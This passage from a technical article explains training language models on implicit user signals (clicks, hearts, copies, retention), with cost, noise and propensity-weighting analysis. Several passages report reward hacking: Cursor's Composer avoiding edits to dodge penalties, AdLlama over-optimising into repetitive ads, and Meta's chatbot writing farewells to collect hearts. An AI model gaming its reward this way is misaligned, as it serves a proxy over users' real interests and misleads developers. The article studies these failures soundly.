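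They also tried two other signals, whether the user pressed a button to get a different answer and a rating of one to four stars, which the app requested for 5% of answers. Strictly speaking, the stars are preference labels, because the app asks for them. Users gave four stars 84% of the time, so most ratings did little to separate good answers from adequate ones.

The chatbot was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that is very weak by today's standards. Irvine and colleagues had it write four candidate answers at each turn and used the reward model to choose which one to show, without retraining the chatbot. This method, called best-of-N sampling (here, N = 4), is a gentler use of a reward than reinforcement learning because the reward model can only choose among answers the chatbot would already write.

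The researchers varied the training set from 62,000 to 24 million examples, and each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. Making the reward model ten times larger added about 5 points. This supports the claim that a heavily used product has an advantage, at least when conversation length is the measure of success.

In the most informative test, Irvine and colleagues gave each group of new users a chatbot with one of three reward models, or with none, and followed them for 30 days.

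| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Retention is the share of users who still use the app on a given day. The reward model trained to keep people talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. With margins of error of about 4.5 points on each retention figure, the second and third results may not differ, but the first is probably lower than both. A company that judged the three by conversation length would have picked the wrong one. (The paper has unfilled placeholders where some other figures should be, so it is best read as a draft.)

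Irvine and colleagues also deliberately slowed the chatbot down. An extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6%. Users react to the whole product, so a slow server can look like a bad answer in the data.

### Learning from ad clicks

Meta has also trained a model on clicks. Its advertising software offers to rewrite an advertiser's text, and the advertiser can run up to five versions of an ad. Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama, the model behind this feature, to write text that more people click on.

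An ad's click rate depends on much more than its wording. A restaurant and an estate agent get very different rates, and so do two pictures for the same restaurant. If a reward model learns to predict click rates directly, much of what it learns is about these differences. Jiang and colleagues therefore preferred to use pairs of texts that an advertiser had tested on the same ad, and they treated the text with the higher click rate as the winner. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, which gave them about seven million pairs at no labelling cost.

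They describe each text as rated by thousands of people and argue that this makes the result less noisy than a few annotators' opinions. Whether it does depends on how close the two texts' click rates are. Suppose people would click on one text 3.0% of the time and on another 3.3% of the time, and Facebook shows each 2,000 times. Chance would put the worse text ahead in about 29% of such pairs, whereas 70% agreement between two annotators implies that each picks the worse text about 18% of the time. Clicks are rare, so each view gives little information about which text is better.

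Comparisons between the texts may also be biased. The tool that ran these ads searches for the best-performing text while they run, so two texts with the same targeting may not have reached the same mix of people. If the tool shows one text to people who click more, that text will look better than it is.

The resulting reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen, only slightly better than chance. Jiang and colleagues then used it for reinforcement learning, with the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They also subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each token in the ad text, because the model being trained otherwise tended to write too much.

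Even this weak reward model proved useful. From February to April 2024, Meta ran an A/B test with 34,849 American advertisers, who created about 640,000 versions of ads. Meta gave half of the advertisers AdLlama and the other half a model trained to imitate example ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, roughly 3.3% against 3.1%. Jiang and colleagues both randomised and analysed the test by advertiser, which avoids the problem with Meta's heart test. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is still wide, from about 0.7% to 13%.

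Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their ads, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8 for advertisers without it. They seem to have liked its suggestions, although its training rewarded only clicks.

The baseline model in this test had no reward training for writing ads, so the result shows that training on clicks beat imitation, but not whether paid comparisons of ad texts would have done as well. Chai's test has the same limitation, because its baseline had no reward model. Meta's heart test is closer to a direct comparison, because its baseline had learned from expert annotators, but Meta added hearts to those labels rather than replacing the labels with hearts.

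### Turning A/B tests into preferences

AdLlama's data depended on advertisers' habit of testing several texts, but a developer can also set up such tests deliberately. In *Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback* (2023), Han, Wei and colleagues propose replacing annotators' judgments with A/B test results.

One person's behaviour is weak evidence about the quality of a single answer. A player may abandon a game because of a dull character or because of an exam the next day. If a developer randomly divides a large number of players into two groups, reasons like the exam should be about equally common in both. The developer then gives the groups the same experience except at one point, such as a single line from a character, and compares how many players return. The version with the higher return rate becomes the preferred answer in a training pair, and the developer trains the reward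 model on these pairs as usual.

The groups have to be large enough to detect the difference. For two equal groups and an outcome such as returning or not, the number of people needed in each is

$$n = \frac{\Big(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two groups' rates and $\bar p$ is their average. In this formula, $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, $\beta$ is the accepted risk of missing one that does, and the $z$ terms are the matching values from the normal distribution. With the paper's settings of 5% and 20%, these values are 1.96 and 0.84. To detect a rise in the share of returning players from 20% to 21%, the developer needs about 25,600 people in each group. All of those people together produce one preference.

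Each test has four possible outcomes: the first version wins, the second wins, they tie, or the test is inconclusive because a difference appeared but the groups were smaller than the formula requires. After an inconclusive test, the developer can recruit larger groups and try again. Han, Wei and colleagues record a tie whenever they find no significant difference, which is questionable because a small test can easily miss a real one. A reward model trained on such ties would learn to score some better answers no higher than worse ones.

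The method has two extensions. When there are more than two answers, the developer tests every pair and combines the results into a ranking using Elo, the rating system from chess. When outcomes arrive at different times, such as clicks today and retention after 30 days, the developer can either update the policy as each result comes in or combine them all into one reward. Combining them lets the developer weight each outcome, but it requires predicting outcomes that haven't arrived yet, which adds errors.

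The experiment offers only weak support for the proposal. The researchers trained a model to write product comments that would attract clicks. They plot scores from a program that rates the comments' emotional tone, and report that the click rate improved but not by how much. The proposal's value is in randomising what users see, because a developer who only records what users happen to see and do can't be sure that the answers caused the behaviour.

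### Code editors and help desks

Products that complete a task get more informative signals than a heart, because the user either keeps the work or doesn't. Cursor's Tab model, trained on which code suggestions programmers accept, makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate, according to Jackson and colleagues. Together, these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. If programmers used to accept 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79 and see about 21 fewer unwanted ones. This helps in a tool that interrupts people as they type, but the model may have become better at withholding unwanted suggestions rather than at writing code.

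Developers must also decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This rule records a rejection even when a programmer takes eleven seconds to read a long suggestion and then accepts it.

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported results for Composer, which carries out longer coding tasks. In a live A/B test, the share of its edits that stayed in the programmer's code rose by 2.28%, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new version was also 10.3% faster. Given how users on Chai reacted to a one-second delay, some of the drop in complaints may be due to speed.

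Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training, but argue that it is also harder to get away with, because users with work to do will not tolerate it. Their own experience only partly supports this. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward could not penalise code the model hadn't written. Cursor's engineers discovered this by monitoring how often the model edited code, and they changed the reward. Users' reactions had been part of the reward throughout, but had not stopped the habit on their own.

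GitHub used a different source of reward for next edit suggestions, its rival to Tab. It first trained the model on a small set of high-quality edits, then used reinforcement learning with a grader it designed to judge the quality of suggestions. The grader can score suggestions that no user has seen, so GitHub could train on a broader set of unlabelled code. The drawback is that the grader's designers decide what counts as a good edit.

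The customer service vendor Fin reports that one large gaming company's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75% when Fin replaced a general-purpose model with its own Apex model. The share of unresolved conversations therefore fell by 22%. This is the vendor's account of one client, and Fin calls it the largest jump it has ever seen from a single change. Fin also reports 16.5% fewer hallucinations (invented facts) for the later Apex 2.0, which matters because a customer can leave satisfied with a wrong answer.

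Fin's search model, which finds the help pages that an answer draws on, uses customer data in another way. The company behind Fin had said that its custom models would learn from every resolved conversation. *Finetuning Retrieval for Fin* (Patel, 2025) explains that, in practice, the training data came from about two million real customer questions, but a language model supplied most of the judgement. A page counted as a good match if Fin had used it in an answer and the language model had scored it highly, and as a bad match if Fin had not used it and the score was low.

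The company reserved customers' behaviour for the final check. In A/B tests, the new search model raised Fin's resolution rate in English and in other languages, though Patel withholds the size of the gain for competitive reasons. Customers supplied realistic questions and a test of the finished product, so the company got much of the benefit of real use without having to decide which help page deserved credit for each resolved conversation.

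### When the signal is the goal

A click is enough for an advertiser who only wants people to visit a web page, but most advertisers want something more, such as a sale or a donation. Jiang and colleagues describe AdLlama's higher click rate as a better return on advertisers' money, but this follows only if the extra visitors buy as often as the others do. People who click because a catchy phrase made them curious may buy less often. The researchers analysed clicks, views and the number of ads that advertisers created, so their test doesn't show whether sales rose.

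A signal can be one party's goal but only a proxy for another's. Intercom says that charging for resolutions tied its revenue directly to Fin's performance and so aligned its interests with its clients'. Each resolution earned Intercom money, but clients wanted their customers to be helped, and a resolution could be counted when a customer had silently given up. A business that trains on the event it bills for is likely to get a model that is good at producing that event.

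Cursor's two products, Tab and Composer, show how a developer can move a reward signal closer to its goal. A programmer who accepts a suggestion from Tab may delete the code a minute later. For Composer, Cursor also checks whether the edit is still there afterwards. That check takes longer, but code that only looks right at first is less likely to pass it. Even code that survives can contain a bug that nobody has noticed.

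Even when the signal is exactly what a developer wants to improve, training on a reward model's predictions of it can go wrong. Clicks may be all that an advertiser wants, but AdLlama was trained on a reward model's predictions of clicks. As training went on, the scores kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. This is *over-optimisation*, in which training against an imperfect reward keeps raising the score after the quality it stands for has begun to fall. To decide when to stop training, Jiang and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on different data, and had people compare a small number of texts, so they still needed human judgement even though their clicks were free.

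When a signal is only a proxy for the goal, a developer can test it by raising the signal and checking whether the goal improves too. Irvine and colleagues did this in 2023 with a chatbot that is now obsolete, and found that longer conversations were a poor guide to which users would return. In 2025, Meta had far better models, much more data and users already in randomly assigned groups. It could have tested the link between hearts and retention directly by counting how many people in each group came back, although the effect might have been too small to detect.

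## What a usable piece of feedback costs

Meta's researchers paid nothing for the seven million pairs of ad texts they used to train AdLlama. A human comparison costs about $1, and sometimes over $10, according to Lambert's figures for 2026. An AI label costs less than one cent. To choose between these sources, a developer also needs to know what each price excludes and how much each record reveals about what people want.

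### Prices

The price gap between human and AI labels used to be smaller. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) used 2023 prices to estimate that comparing two summaries cost $0.67 with a human annotator and $0.06 with GPT-4, which made AI labels about 11 times cheaper. The human estimate was based on 304 words of reading at Google Cloud's annotation price of about 11 cents per 50 words. The GPT-4 estimate counted the tokens for judging each pair twice, once in each order. By Lambert's figures, AI labels are now at least 100 times cheaper, although the example given is GPT-4o, and a newer model that reasons at length before each verdict may cost more.

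Lambert's prices for human labels are consistent with current wages. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates in December 2026. Developers pay more because vendors take a share. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that workers receive 60–70% of what customers spend through Mercor, a marketplace for this kind of work. If other vendors keep about a third, an annotator paid $50 an hour costs the developer $75 an hour. At that price, $1 buys 48 seconds of judging and $10 buys eight minutes, which is enough time to compare two short answers but not to check a contract.

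Experts cost much more than non-experts. Mercor puts its average contracted rate for experts at $90 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, lists offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and $120 for software engineers. Rates also differ widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives median hourly rates for law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, which ranged from $24 at one platform to $300 at another on December 4, 2026. These jobs include tasks other than comparing outputs, so the rates are only a guide to the price of expert labels.

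*GDPval* allows an estimate of the cost per comparison. Experts took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded the work produced for a task. The researchers valued that time at $86, using median wages for each occupation, but noted that experts this experienced probably cost more. At Mercor's average rate, 109 minutes comes to $164 in pay, or roughly $230 to $270 including the vendor's share.

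### What the price leaves out

A developer can't usually buy a few hundred labels as a trial. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, which would buy 100,000 labels at $5 each. Suppose these arrive in six equal weekly batches, and the developer throws away half of the first and a quarter of the second because annotators are still learning the instructions. It keeps 87,500 labels at $5.71 each. Its staff also have to write the instructions, check the batches and sometimes chase the vendor. Lambert recounts that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

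Business signals also have fixed costs. Engineers must record each answer together with the prompt, the model version and what the user did next, which may happen weeks later. They must also remove personal details. Mercor, which also helps businesses sell data from their daily work, has software that masks more than 60 categories of identifying information. Retraining on fresh reactions adds to the cost. Each round of training for Meta's chatbot used 256 H100 processors for one to two days, according to Han and colleagues.

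The largest hidden drawback of business signals may be that bad answers cause problems for customers instead of being read by annotators who are paid to find them. The company can also lose money. In the A/B test of returning players, which had about 25,600 people in each group, a new version that lowered the return rate by one percentage point would mean about 256 fewer returning players. If a returning player is worth $20 to the company, it would lose about $5,100 to learn a single preference between two versions.

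Meta's test of hearts had a milder downside of this kind. At the rates Han and colleagues measured, the aggressive version wrote about 21,000 more farewells per million answers than the baseline. The financial cost of the feedback doesn't include any effect this had on users' trust in the chatbot.

### Rare signals need a lot of traffic

If users heart about 0.1% of messages, as they did with the Meta chatbot, a developer needs about 100 million messages to collect 100,000 hearts. Han and colleagues used roughly that many hearted answers, which made up 10% of their million training examples, though they may have repeated some to reach that share. Collecting 100,000 hearts would take 100 days for a product that sends a million messages a day, and 27 years for one that sends 10,000 a day.

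By the same arithmetic, if a heart were worth as much as a human label, at $1 to $10, the feedback from 100 million messages would be worth roughly $100,000 to $1 million, or 0.1 to 1 cent per message. The smaller product would collect feedback worth $10 to $100 a day, which might not cover the wages of the engineer who maintains the logging. Even these estimates are high, because a heart rates only one answer and doesn't compare two, as a label does.

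Other signals are easier to collect. People clicked on about 3% of the ads in Meta's test, so collecting 100,000 clicks takes a little over three million views. About 1.5% of the car maker's sales leads converted, so 100,000 sales would take nearly seven million leads, plus a month's wait to see whether the last of them buy.

A rare signal also requires a larger A/B test. Under the usual sample-size formula, a developer needs about 1.6 million prompts per group to detect a 10% increase in hearts from a base rate of 0.1%. Meta guaranteed only a million per group, which is one reason to doubt the 9.7% rise for its moderate version. Detecting the 28% rise for the aggressive version takes only about 230,000 prompts per group.

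### What noise costs

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the records have a flip rate of $f$. A then gets votes from its own supporters whose records are right and from B's supporters whose records are wrong. The share of records that favour A is

$$q = (1-f)\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q - \tfrac12 = (1-2f)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

*ROPO* (2024) derives the same formula for the preferences that a model learns from randomly flipped comparisons. If 55% of people prefer A and the flip rate is 0.2, A's share of the records falls to 53%. The flips shrink A's lead and make it harder to distinguish from chance, but they don't reverse it as long as the flip rate is below one half.

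A developer who knows the flip rate can undo the shrinkage by computing $\hat p = (\hat q - f)/(1-2f)$, where $\hat q$ is the observed share and $\hat p$ the corrected one. But dividing by $1-2f$ magnifies the random error in $\hat q$ too. The variance, which is the average squared size of that random error, grows by the square of the factor:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{q(1-q)}{n\,(1-2f)^2}$$

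Here $n$ is the number of records. When opinion is nearly evenly split, $q(1-q)$ is close to one quarter with or without flips. So $n$ noisy records are worth about $n(1-2f)^2$ error-free ones, and the developer can divide the price of a record by $(1-2f)^2$ to get the cost per error-free equivalent.

| Flip rate | Value relative to clean data | Records needed to match one clean label | Cost per clean equivalent at $5 a label |
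|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | $5.00 |
| 0.1 | 64% | 1.6 | $7.80 |
| 0.2 | 36% | 2.8 | $13.90 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 6.3 | $31.30 |
| 0.4 | 4% | 25 | $125 |
| 0.45 | 1% | 100 | $500 |

The same price appears in the theory of training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the policy's shortfall from the best possible one is at most of the order of

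$$\frac{1}{1-2f}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters that the training adjusts. To keep this limit fixed as the flip rate rises, $n$ must grow in proportion to $1/(1-2f)^2$. Their result is an upper limit on the error, so real training may suffer less.

The table understates how many extra records noise requires when people nearly all agree. If 95% of people prefer A, a flip rate of 0.2 means that the developer needs about ten times as many records for the same precision, not 2.8 times. This rarely matters, because a few records are enough to identify the preferred option when its lead is so large.

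A developer can estimate the value of its labels from how often annotators agree. With independent errors, the agreement rate is $a = (1-f)^2 + f^2$, as before, so

$$(1-2f)^2 = 2a - 1$$

Labels from annotators who agree 70% of the time are worth 40% as much as clean ones, so at $5 per label, the equivalent of one clean label costs $12.50. That cost is $25 at 60% agreement and about $8.30 at 80%. The experts in *GDPval* agreed 71% of the time, so at $86 per comparison, the equivalent of one clean comparison costs about $205.

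The formula can also help a developer decide whether to pay three annotators to judge the same pair. If annotators agree 70% of the time, the majority vote of three $5 labels is wrong about 9% of the time and costs $22 per clean equivalent. Spending the same $15 on single labels for three different pairs costs $12.50 per clean equivalent. Repeated labels are useful for building a reliable test set and measuring disagreement, but a developer with plenty of prompts gets more training value from new pairs.

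Noise does little harm to a company with enough free data. Even if clicks had picked the worse ad text 45% of the time, Meta's seven million pairs would have been worth about 70,000 clean labels, or $350,000 at $5 each. Such a company can even add noise to protect its users' privacy. If it flips a random quarter of their yes-or-no signals before storing them, no single record reveals what a person did, but the company needs four times as much data for the same precision. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) likewise finds that protecting labels multiplies the part of the error due to limited data.

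### What bias costs

These calculations assume that mistakes are equally likely in either direction. When they aren't, the cost per clean equivalent can be badly misleading, as it was for the labels Li and colleagues collected from GPT-3.5. A comparison by three human annotators cost ¥6.3. Labelling a prompt with nine answers, or 36 pairs, cost ¥0.32 with GPT-3.5, which is less than ¥0.01 per pair. Its labels matched people's only 58.6% of the time. If its mistakes had been random, each label would have been worth 3% of a clean one, and a clean equivalent would have cost about ¥0.30, roughly a twentieth of the human price. But the mistakes tended to favour well-styled answers, and the model trained on these labels satisfied people less often.

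The standard way to combine the two kinds of error is to add the square of the bias to the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{v}{n}$$

The left-hand side is the average squared error of the estimate, $b$ is the bias and $v$ is the variance of a single record. For yes-or-no data, $v$ is at most one quarter. Collecting more records reduces the second term but doesn't change the first.

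Suppose 55% of users would prefer answer A to answer B if they considered both. A developer with $5,000 can buy 1,000 labels at $5 each. Assume for now that the labels are unbiased and free of flips. The estimated share of users who prefer A then has a *standard error*, the typical size of its random error, of 0.016, so it will usually fall between 0.52 and 0.58. The developer will choose A more than 99% of the time.

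The developer could instead count a million clicks that its product has already recorded, which gives a standard error of only 0.0005. But suppose that B has a catchier opening, and six in every hundred users prefer A but click on B. The bias is then −0.06, the estimate of A's share is 0.49, and the developer is almost certain to choose B. If only one user in a hundred does this, the estimate is 0.54. The developer correctly chooses A, and the estimate is closer to the truth than the one from labels usually is.

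| Source | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labels for $5,000 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | A, more than 99% of the time |
| A million clicks | −0.06 | 0.0005 | 0.060 | B, almost always |
| A million clicks | −0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.010 | A, almost always |

The total error in the table is the square root of the average squared error. Matching the total error of the more biased clicks takes about 70 unbiased labels, which cost $350. Relying on those 70 labels would still lead to the wrong answer about 20% of the time, but relying on the clicks would do so almost every time. Matching the less biased clicks would take about 2,500 labels and cost more than $12,000. A difference of five percentage points in bias therefore changes the value of the same million clicks from $350 to more than $12,000.

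Statisticians describe this with an *effective sample size*, which *Missing data as data* defines as the size of a simple random sample with the same average squared error. The million clicks with a bias of −0.06 have an effective sample size of about 69, and ten million clicks with the same bias would hardly raise it.

Surveys have the same problem. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys that estimated how many adults in India had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine in mid-2021. The larger survey had a median sample of 25,000 people but did not select them at random. Its errors averaged 37% against India's vaccination records, compared with 14% for a designed survey of about 2,700 people. The smaller survey was biased too, but choosing respondents more carefully improved accuracy more than surveying nine times as many people.

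### When the labels are biased too

Paid labels are biased too, and their bias can be as large as the one that made the clicks unusable. Lee and colleagues asked people to compare summaries from a model trained on human labels with summaries from the same model before that training. People preferred the trained model's summaries 73% of the time, but those summaries were also longer, averaging 161 characters against 132. When the researchers estimated the result for summaries of equal length, the figure fell to 61%. A preference for length may therefore have added 12 percentage points, twice the bias in the click example. Some of that may reflect real quality, since a longer summary can include more of the original, and the researchers acknowledge that their adjustment is imperfect.

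Suppose the developer's 1,000 labels have a bias of −0.03. Their typical error rises from 0.016 to 0.034, and the developer chooses A about 90% of the time. The labels are still better than clicks with a bias of −0.06, but now much worse than clicks with a bias of −0.01. Spending another $5,000 on 1,000 more labels would only reduce the error to 0.032. The developer would do better to spend the money on clearer guidelines or on annotators who can check the facts.

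AI labels have the same weakness as clicks, in a stronger form. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels are the reverse. At one cent each, $5,000 buys 500,000 AI labels, enough to make their random error negligible, so the concern is their bias. An AI labeller with low bias can be excellent value. When Lee and colleagues trained one model on AI labels and another on human labels, people liked the two models' summaries equally.

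The developer therefore needs to pay to find out how biased each source is. Suppose it compares the clicks with unbiased labels and wants to measure the bias with a standard error half as large as the bias itself. This takes about 275 labels, or $1,375, for a bias of −0.06, and about 9,900 labels, or $49,500, for a bias of −0.01. A large bias is cheap to detect, but confirming that a signal is nearly unbiased can cost more than buying labels in the first place.

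These are the costs for a single pair of answers. If the signal has the same bias on thousands of pairs, the developer can pay for the checks once and spread the cost across all of them. But the bias often depends on the answers. If flattery sways users, their clicks will be misleading when one answer flatters them and accurate when neither does. A check that averages over all pairs could then find a small bias and miss a large one on the pairs where flattery matters.

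## When silence is not a "no": correcting for users who do not respond

Most users click nothing whether they like an answer or dislike it, which causes another kind of bias. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found only 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 conversations with a popular Chinese AI assistant, but about 15,000 cases in which a user repeated or rephrased a request. Some of those users may have been content, but a developer who took every missing dislike as approval would be wrong about many of them.

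### What a missing copy can mean

Suppose a chatbot's developer records whether users copy its answers. Wang and colleagues, who study how to train reward models on such signals, describe each record as a product:

$$\text{copy} = \text{preference} \times \text{action}$$

Preference is 1 if the user likes the answer and 0 if not. Action is 1 if the user would copy an answer they liked and 0 if they wouldn't bother. A copy requires both, so a missing copy means that at least one of them is 0. Over many users, this becomes

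$$c = \ell\,t$$

where $c$ is the copy rate, $\ell$ is the share of users who like the answer, and $t$ is the propensity, here the chance that a user who likes the answer copies it.

Propensity varies with the kind of answer. People paste facts into documents, but they rarely paste small talk. In the following example, users like the chat replies more but copy them far less.

| | Factual answers | Chat replies |
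|---|---|---|
| Users who like the answer | 60% | 80% |
| Of those, users who copy it | 50% | 5% |
| Copies per 100 answers | 30 | 4 |
| Correct reward score | 0.41 | 1.39 |
| Score from a naive reward model | −0.85 | −3.18 |

A naive reward model treats every answer that a user doesn't copy as a "no". If it fits the data perfectly under the yes/no loss, it estimates a 30% chance of a "yes" for factual answers and 4% for chat replies. It therefore ranks factual answers above chat replies, which is the wrong order. The scores in the table are the log-odds of these probabilities.

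This does harm mainly because propensity depends on the answer as well as the prompt. If it depended only on the prompt, the answer that more users liked would still get more copies than other answers to the same prompt, and the policy can't choose what users ask. Suppose a user says they are nervous about a job interview, and the policy could offer either a few kind words or a list of practice questions. Even if users prefer the kind words, they are far more likely to copy the list, so the reward model would teach the policy to send lists. Similarly, Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because users tended to give hearts as they left.

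Recording thumbs down as well as thumbs up doesn't correct for users who do not respond. Suppose 80% of users like an answer and 1% of those users click thumbs up, while 4% of the rest click thumbs down. The developer gets equal numbers of each and concludes that users are evenly split. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs that users gave to Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns that these users are a self-selected group. They may be more likely to rate answers that were especially helpful or especially bad.

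### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Search engine researchers have long dealt with a version of this problem called *position bias*. People look at the top of a list more often than the bottom, and they can't click on a result they haven't noticed. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) sets out the usual model, in which a user sees the result at a given rank with some probability, called the propensity, and then clicks if it is relevant.

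If the developer knows the propensity, *inverse-propensity weighting* can remove the bias. Suppose 90% of users look at the first result and 20% look at the fifth. The first result is relevant to 40% of users, so in 1,000 searches it gets 360 clicks. The fifth is relevant to 60% and gets 120. Dividing each count by its propensity gives 400 and 600, which restores the correct order. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) uses this weighting to train a ranking model, so the developer doesn't need many clicks on the same query.

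The same division works for the copied answers: 30 copies divided by 0.5 is 60, and 4 divided by 0.05 is 80. To use it in training, the developer also has to remove some of the false "no" records. Lin, Zhou and colleagues, in *ReCRec*, give the standard loss for each answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPW}} = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{1}{t}\log q - \Big(1-\dfrac{1}{t}\Big)\log(1-q) & \text{if the user copies it}\\[6pt] -\log(1-q) & \text{if not}\end{cases}$$

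where $q$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the user likes the answer. With a propensity of 5%, each copy counts as 20 "yes" votes and minus 19 "no" votes. Among 100 chat replies, the four copies therefore contribute 80 "yes" votes and cancel 76 of the 96 "no" votes from the other replies. That leaves 80 against 20, as it should.

Such large weights make the result unstable. Lin and colleagues give a formula in which the variance of one weighted record is proportional to $\ell(1/t-\ell)$. This is 15.4 for the chat replies, compared with 0.16 if everyone who liked a reply copied it, so the developer needs 96 times as many records for the same precision. With 1,000 chat replies, the estimate of 80% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Developers often cap the largest weights to reduce this error, but the cap brings back some of the bias.

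The weights also have to be accurate. If the developer thinks the propensity for chat replies is 10% when it is really 5%, the corrected estimate is 40%, and the factual answers again score higher. *CausalRM* applies propensity weights to users' feedback on language models' answers, so it too depends on good estimates of who responds.

### Moving results to measure the propensity

A search engine's developers can estimate propensities, or how likely users are to look at each position, by showing the same result in different positions. If a result gets 90 clicks in the top position and 20 in the fifth over equal numbers of searches, users must look at the top position 4.5 times as often, because the result's relevance hasn't changed. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) notes that randomly swapping results is the most effective way to estimate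 propensities, but it makes the search results worse for users. An alternative is to use clicks from several versions of a search engine that already rank results differently.

If results never move between positions, the effects of relevance and position can't be separated using clicks. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyse a common model that has one network for relevance and another for position. The model adds their outputs and converts the sum into a click probability. If a result always appears in first place, raising its relevance score by any amount and lowering the first-place score by the same amount leaves the predicted clicks unchanged.

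Once the result also appears in second place, the same change in relevance must fit both positions. Not every result has to appear in every position, as long as swaps link all the positions in a chain. Hager and colleagues proved that similar results at different positions can also provide approximate links, if the relevance network gives similar results similar scores. More data of the same kind doesn't create links, and *Identifiability Matters* (2023) finds that links can be missing even in large real-world datasets.

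Chatbots make this harder. A developer can move a web page from fifth place to first, but can't learn anything useful by moving a reply into an unrelated conversation. The developer could instead hide the copy button from a random half of users. If the share of factual answers that users copy then falls from 30% to 15%, the developer learns that hiding the button halves the propensity, but not whether it fell from 100% to 50% or from 50% to 25%.

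Knowing only the ratio is enough for many searches, because the unknown scale is the same for every result and doesn't affect their order. But factual answers and chat replies each have their own unknown scale, so the ratio alone isn't enough to compare them.

### Treating silence as unlabelled

In a different approach, *positive-unlabelled learning*, the developer treats copied answers as ones users liked and the rest as unlabelled, because users liked some of those and not others. The developer then tries to estimate how many of the unlabelled answers users liked.

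Most of these methods assume that the propensity is the same for every answer users like, according to the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018). The copied answers are then a random sample of the liked ones, and the share of users who like an answer is its copy rate divided by a constant. Under this assumption, even the naive reward model ranks answers correctly, but it underestimates how many users like them.

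The assumption fails in the example. With equal numbers of factual answers and chat replies, the average propensity for liked answers is $0.34/1.40$, or about 24%. Dividing both copy rates by 24% implies that 16% of users like the chat replies and an impossible 124% like the factual answers.

Even a constant propensity is hard to estimate. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that few positive labels can mean either few positive cases or a low chance of labelling them. One common solution is to assume that every case in some group is positive. For example, if all users like a certain kind of answer and 24% of them copy it, the propensity is 24%.

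This approach can also allow for propensities that differ between groups. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) suggests dividing the data by whatever affects the propensity and solving each part separately. In the example, the developer would need two sets of responses that everyone likes, one of factual answers and one of chat replies. The method also requires records of everything that affects the propensity. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out that the assumption fails when labelling depends on something missing from the data. If people copy less on phones, for instance, the developer needs to know who was using one.

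### ImplicitRM's four groups

Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM for cases where silence is ambiguous and the chance that a user responds varies. They adapted it from ReCRec, which Lin and colleagues developed for recommending products and films. In that setting, silence usually means that the user never saw the item.

The method sorts each answer into one of four groups, according to whether the user liked it and whether they were "active", meaning willing to copy an answer they liked. Only the liked-and-active group produces copies. The other three look identical in the data, so ImplicitRM estimates the probability that an uncopied answer belongs to each one. If $\hat\ell$ is the estimated chance that the user likes the answer and $\hat t$ is the estimated propensity, Bayes' rule gives

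$$\phi_{\text{liked, passive}} = \frac{\hat\ell(1-\hat t)}{1-\hat\ell\hat t}, \quad \phi_{\text{disliked, active}} = \frac{(1-\hat\ell)\hat t}{1-\hat\ell\hat t}, \quad \phi_{\text{disliked, passive}} = \frac{(1-\hat\ell)(1-\hat t)}{1-\hat\ell\hat t}$$

The denominator is the probability of no copy. (The method also adds a tiny constant to each group to avoid numerical problems.) With the correct estimates, the example gives these probabilities for an uncopied answer:

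| Group | Factual answer | Chat reply |
|---|---|---|
| Liked, passive | 43% | 79% |
| Disliked, active | 29% | 1% |
| Disliked, passive | 29% | 20% |

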